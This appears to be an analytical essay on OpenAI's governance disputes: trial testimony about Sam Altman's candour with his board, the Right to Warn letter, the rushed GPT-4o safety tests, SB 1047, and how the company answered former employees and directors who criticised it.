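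Toner repeated the claim about ChatGPT. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, supported her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Zilis as saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. But her account fits Toner's and suggests that at least some directors had expected to hear about the launch.

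In a deposition reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty.

Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023 and now runs a rival company, said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was at times deceptive with her. She also described a specific case, reported in Futurism's *Under Oath*, in which Altman incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. This is the closest match to Toner's claim about safety processes, although Toner alleged that Altman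 had misinformed the board rather than an executive. Altman's statement to Murati could also have been an honest mistake.

Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Sutskever later signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to save the company from destruction. Sutskever had spent months gathering evidence and estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). That stake gave him a great deal to lose by damaging the company. He also helped OpenAI's defence by testifying that nobody had promised the company would stay a nonprofit.

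The memo partly resolves the defenders' complaint about proof, since it shows that a senior insider made the accusation in writing before the dismissal rather than as an excuse afterwards. But the witnesses are not fully independent of one another. Toner testified that the move against Altman began when Sutskever confided in her, so some of what the directors believed in November 2023 came from him, though their complaints about ChatGPT did not.

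Murati distrusted Altman but testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Altman testified on 12 May. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether people Altman did business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He disagreed with Molo's account of Sutskever's testimony. He said he was not aware of McCauley's accusation of a toxic culture of lying "in those words", although Taylor and Summers had objected to that phrase in print two years earlier. KTVU quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and reports that he said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings".

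In Geneva he had disputed what Toner remembered. Here, by speaking of "misunderstandings", he allowed that directors had come away with false or missing information and denied only that he had intended it. Intent is much harder to establish from outside, and Toner had said that a series of innocent explanations was what wore the board down.

Taylor also testified, on 11 and 12 May. Wang and KTVU mention his testimony but report nothing he said about Altman's candour, so their accounts do not show whether he stood by describing Altman as "highly forthcoming" under oath. Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025) reported that Summers had left the board in November 2025, when he withdrew from public roles over his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein.

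### The verdict

On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The judge had given the nine jurors a form with eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, they answered yes to Question 1, whether the time limit barred the claim that the defendants had breached a charitable trust, and to Question 3, which asked the same about unjust enrichment. Under the form's instructions, they then had to skip the other questions.

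The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes Toner and McCauley's allegations. Musk's claims were about charitable assets and who profited from them, so the jury would not have ruled directly on the allegations even if it had answered every question on the verdict form. Jurors might have considered Altman's honesty when deciding whether to believe his testimony, but nobody asked them whether he had lied to his board.

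OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was "substantive" and that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). But the jury made a factual finding only about when Musk's time to sue ran out, not about the rest of his story. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Molo said he would appeal.

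### Could the board have governed?

Toner and McCauley argued that Altman had lied, but their conclusion about self-governance depends more on what happened after they dismissed him. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Toner and McCauley reasoned that if a nonprofit board with the power to dismiss him could not withstand commercial pressure, no AI company's board could.

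A rival explanation is that the directors botched the firing. They told almost nobody in advance, held no full inquiry and gave staff only one phrase as an explanation. Murati's testimony supports this, because she had her own serious complaints about Altman and still could not get a justification that satisfied her. A board that had prepared its case might have kept more of the staff on its side.

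Preparation would not have removed the commercial pressure, though. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, testified that he never demanded Altman's return. He also said that Microsoft had prepared to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff if necessary. Employees with somewhere else to go could threaten to leave however good the board's reasons were. The failed dismissal shows that the board's legal power to remove Altman was of little use once the staff and the largest investor could leave the company without employees, though one case cannot show that self-governance always fails.

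Taylor and Summers replied that OpenAI supported "effective regulation" and that Altman had "implored" lawmakers to regulate AI, but they did not really defend self-governance. Supporting "effective regulation" commits the company to little, since the dispute is over which rules count as effective, and Altman has also said he is "super nervous about regulatory overreach".

The new board has at least gained expertise. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the directors who arrived after Altman's dismissal lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, but Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher, joined in August 2024. Kolter told the jury that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, and said, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He knows more about AI safety than most company directors,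 but like Toner and McCauley before him, he depends heavily on what OpenAI's executives choose to tell him.

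## Replies to the Right to Warn letter and later critics

On 4 June 2024, five days after Taylor and Summers defended Altman in *The Economist*, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked every company building advanced AI to let its staff speak about the risks, and did not mention Altman.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. Five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, four of whom still worked at the company, signed anonymously. The remaining two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

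The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than the public about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts. An engineer who thinks her company is about to release a dangerous model may have seen nothing illegal, so those laws might not help her. Her confidentiality agreement may also stop her from telling anyone outside the company.

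### Four requests and one statement

OpenAI replied the same day with a short statement, quoted by Android Authority (2024) and Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It began by saying the company was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems". This opening doesn't address any of the signatories' four requests. It makes more sense as a reply to Kokotajlo, who had told *The New York Times*, for an article published that day, that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AI smarter than people.

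The signatories' first request was that companies not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. OpenAI did not mention this request in its statement, but it had already dropped the non-disparagement clause for most people in May. Later in June, it stopped using tender offers as a threat. It did not promise never to use such a clause again.

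The signatories also wanted current and former staff to be able to raise concerns anonymously with the company's board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that understood the technology. The process had to be "verifiably anonymous", presumably so that people who feared for their jobs would not have to rely on the company's word. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline". OpenAI (2026) said, when publishing its Raising Concerns Policy, that it had introduced the hotline in April 2024, two months before the letter. The hotline was therefore not a concession to the signatories, some of whom could already have used it.

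OpenAI has only partly met the letter's request that current and former employees be able to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle hotline reports of possible legal or policy violations, and the company may pass some issues to its board's audit committee. An employee who objected to a release that the leadership wanted would therefore be reporting it to people who worked for that leadership. OpenAI confirms in its policy that employees may go to government agencies, but it offers no independent organisation and describes the hotline as a service for employees, without mentioning former employees. In its June 2024 statement, the company also named the new Safety and Security Committee as a place to take concerns, although Altman was then still a member.

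The signatories' third request was for a culture of open criticism, in which companies would let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society, but it did not say whether its own employees could join the debate.

The signatories' last request, and the hardest to grant, was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that staff should first use a proper anonymous process, once one existed, and should not release confidential material unnecessarily. OpenAI's statement did not address this request. Its 2026 policy comes close to refusing it, since current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects. The company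 gives national security as a reason.

OpenAI has a reasonable case. Nobody can take back a leak, and under the signatories' proposal a worried employee might be the only judge of whether the other routes had failed. Some employees would judge wrongly. But the signatories had proposed to address this by letting an independent organisation hear the concern first. OpenAI declined to set up that route, which weakens its objection that employees would be judging for themselves.

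In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said the firings would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It is unclear whether they had tried other routes first, so the case is only loosely relevant to the fourth request.

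The letter was difficult for OpenAI to answer in detail because the signatories wrote about the whole industry and accused no company of a specific act. The signatories said confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that readers' reactions would depend on what they already thought of the AI safety movement. In August 2024 two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, wrote to Altman about protecting whistleblowers, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

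### The rushed tests of GPT-4o

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests of GPT-4o, released that May. The tests looked for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and were the first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said the testers had squeezed the work into one week to meet a launch date set by the leadership. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

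Spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that the company had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work. An unnamed member of the preparedness team, speaking for OpenAI, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but called the timing "squeezed" and "just not the best way to do it".

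He also described precautions that the critics had not mentioned. In April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready. It also warned the advisers reviewing the results that they would have little time.

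This is one of OpenAI's better replies to a former or current insider, because it conceded the main facts and gave outsiders something to assess. The fallback plan mattered because a team that can release another model on the same day is under less pressure to approve the new one. It would not have helped if the testers had missed a danger because they were in a hurry. But even the dismayed employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so their complaint was about the process and what it might mean for a more dangerous model.

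Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's safety tests, on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, the highest level at which its own rules allowed a release. The promise of more time looks doubtful, because City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported the following spring that the company had shortened its testing. OpenAI answered that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests on "near final" models. Testing a slightly earlier version can be enough if the model is far from any dangerous ability, but this becomes riskier as models get closer to one.

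### The letter on SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature was about to vote on Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of AI models costing more than $100 million to test whether their models could help cause mass casualties or attacks on public infrastructure. It would also have protected employees who reported a dangerous model to the state's attorney general, even if nobody had broken a law. This protection was close to what the Right to Warn signatories wanted.

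On 21 August Jason Kwon wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, to oppose it. The next day, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders that they were "disappointed but not surprised". They wrote that they had resigned because they had lost trust that OpenAI would develop its systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They accused Altman of calling for regulation but opposing it once a real bill appeared, and pointed out that OpenAI had already accepted most of the bill's requirements as voluntary commitments.

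A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred to Kwon's letter. The letter (OpenAI, 2024) partly supports this reply. Kwon argued that federal agencies, which have the expertise, should handle risks such as biological weapons, and that separate state laws would leave companies with a patchwork of rules. He did not oppose all regulation, and he listed federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed, including one to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress.

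Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that Congress was unlikely to pass meaningful rules in time, and that the federal proposals did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. Kwon did not mention the California bill's whistleblower provisions in his letter, although OpenAI's former staff cared about them a great deal. He also warned that companies might leave California. The two former employees answered that leaving would not exempt a company, because the bill covered anyone doing business in the state.

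Their letter also made accusations that had little to do with the bill, including that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns and that GPT-4 had gone to users in India too early, in breach of the company's internal safety procedures. Kokotajlo had given more detail in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), saying that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand people in India an early OpenAI model without approval. Asked about his comments, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues, but she neither confirmed nor denied the breach.

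The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that protects whistleblowers at large AI developers.

### The court brief and The OpenAI Files

Four of the Right to Warn signatories, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright, were among the twelve former employees who tried to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed their brief, in which they argued that OpenAI would betray its mission if it removed the nonprofit's control over the business. In a declaration, Markov wrote that OpenAI had used its charter, which sets out that mission, as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff, Goldman reported. Markov also accused Altman of lying about the exit agreement.

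OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain, but this did not address the whole complaint, because a nonprofit can survive, and even grow rich from its shares, without controlling the company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions then before her, so she did not decide whether the twelve former employees were right. In May, however, OpenAI dropped its plan to make the business independent and said that the nonprofit would keep control, according to *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). The former employees got much of what they wanted, though other critics and two state attorneys general had also been pressing the company.

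The next month, two outside watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, which drew on accounts from insiders. The files collected legal complaints, press reports and open letters about the company's leadership, safety and finances. The Tech Oversight Project's announcement, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), accused Altman of repeatedly lying to board members. The groups also listed companies, such as the energy company Helion, that they believed Altman had invested in and that did business with OpenAI or were in talks to do so.

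OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions about the report, and it declined to comment for The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). Its leaders do not appear to have replied publicly since. Much of the material had already appeared in the press, so OpenAI may have seen little reason to answer it again. But it had never fully answered some of those earlier reports, and the list of investments raised a question about conflicts of interest that OpenAI could not settle by citing its "track record" on safety.

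### Altman at TED

In April 2025, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, interviewed Altman at its conference in Vancouver and raised the departures from OpenAI's safety teams. Altman said people had different views about AI safety and pointed to the company's track record, much as he had in Geneva a year earlier. Anderson objected that a good record so far was not the issue when AI was becoming so much more powerful. Altman agreed that the stakes would rise and said OpenAI learns to make its systems safe by releasing them and getting feedback while the stakes are still fairly low.

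That is a better argument than the June 2024 statement, because it explains how a good record might help with later models. If users find a fault in a weak model, the company can fix it before building a stronger one. But this only works if faults appear early. Some may appear only in a model powerful enough to do serious damage, and those worried Anderson. When David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and called its culture "broken", a spokesperson listed more specific measures in reply, including closer monitoring during training and pauses when necessary, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

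### Did OpenAI call its critics disgruntled?

No OpenAI leader appears to have publicly called the former employees and directors who spoke out in 2024 and 2025 "disgruntled", a word companies often use to dismiss former employees who criticise them. It is unclear who first described them that way, if anyone did.

OpenAI's leaders were often polite in their replies. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike, and Altman said that Toner cared about a good outcome, though he disputed her memory of events. Taylor was sharper, saying he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting the matter. This was dismissive, but he did not accuse her of acting out of resentment or for money.

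OpenAI came closest to questioning its former employees' motives when it responded to their court brief by mentioning that some of them now worked at Anthropic. The remark can be read as a charge of inconsistency, since at least one of them, Markov, was objecting to a structure that his own employer had. The comparison did not answer the twelve former employees' main objection, which was to the loss of nonprofit control, because no nonprofit had ever controlled Anthropic.

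Twelve days later, more than 30 people, including nine former employees, got a similar response from OpenAI after asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop its restructuring. A spokesperson again said that some of "these former employees" worked at Anthropic. The organisers then pointed out that none of the nine did, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI had probably reused an old statement without checking it, but the statement suggested a conflict of interest that these critics did not have.

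OpenAI was much more direct about Musk, accusing him in a countersuit that same month of using "bad-faith tactics" to slow its business for his own benefit. In its dispute with former employees, the bluntest accusation about motive came from Saunders and Kokotajlo, who wrote that OpenAI's complaints about SB 1047 did not "seem in good faith".

### What the critics stood to gain or lose

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the exit agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024 is good evidence that he was sincere. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company and was prepared to give up his vested equity. OpenAI's promise in May not to cancel anyone's units may have spared him that loss, but he could not have counted on it when he refused.

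Markov's interests are more mixed. He told Goldman that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won, but his new employer, Anthropic, might have gained from OpenAI's troubles. Leike and Schulman also went to Anthropic. But a researcher who thinks OpenAI is careless has an honest reason to join a company he thinks is more careful, so his new job does not show whether his criticism came before his interest in a rival. Among other critics, Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project and Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, according to AIWI. Neither organisation sells a competing chatbot.

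Motive matters more for some of these claims than for others. Anyone can read the exit agreement, and OpenAI's representative confirmed that the GPT-4o tests took one week. Kokotajlo's account of the release in India depends much more on his word. His willingness to lose money is a reason to take him seriously, but it cannot show that he remembered or understood the events correctly. OpenAI could have helped by publishing its records of the approval.
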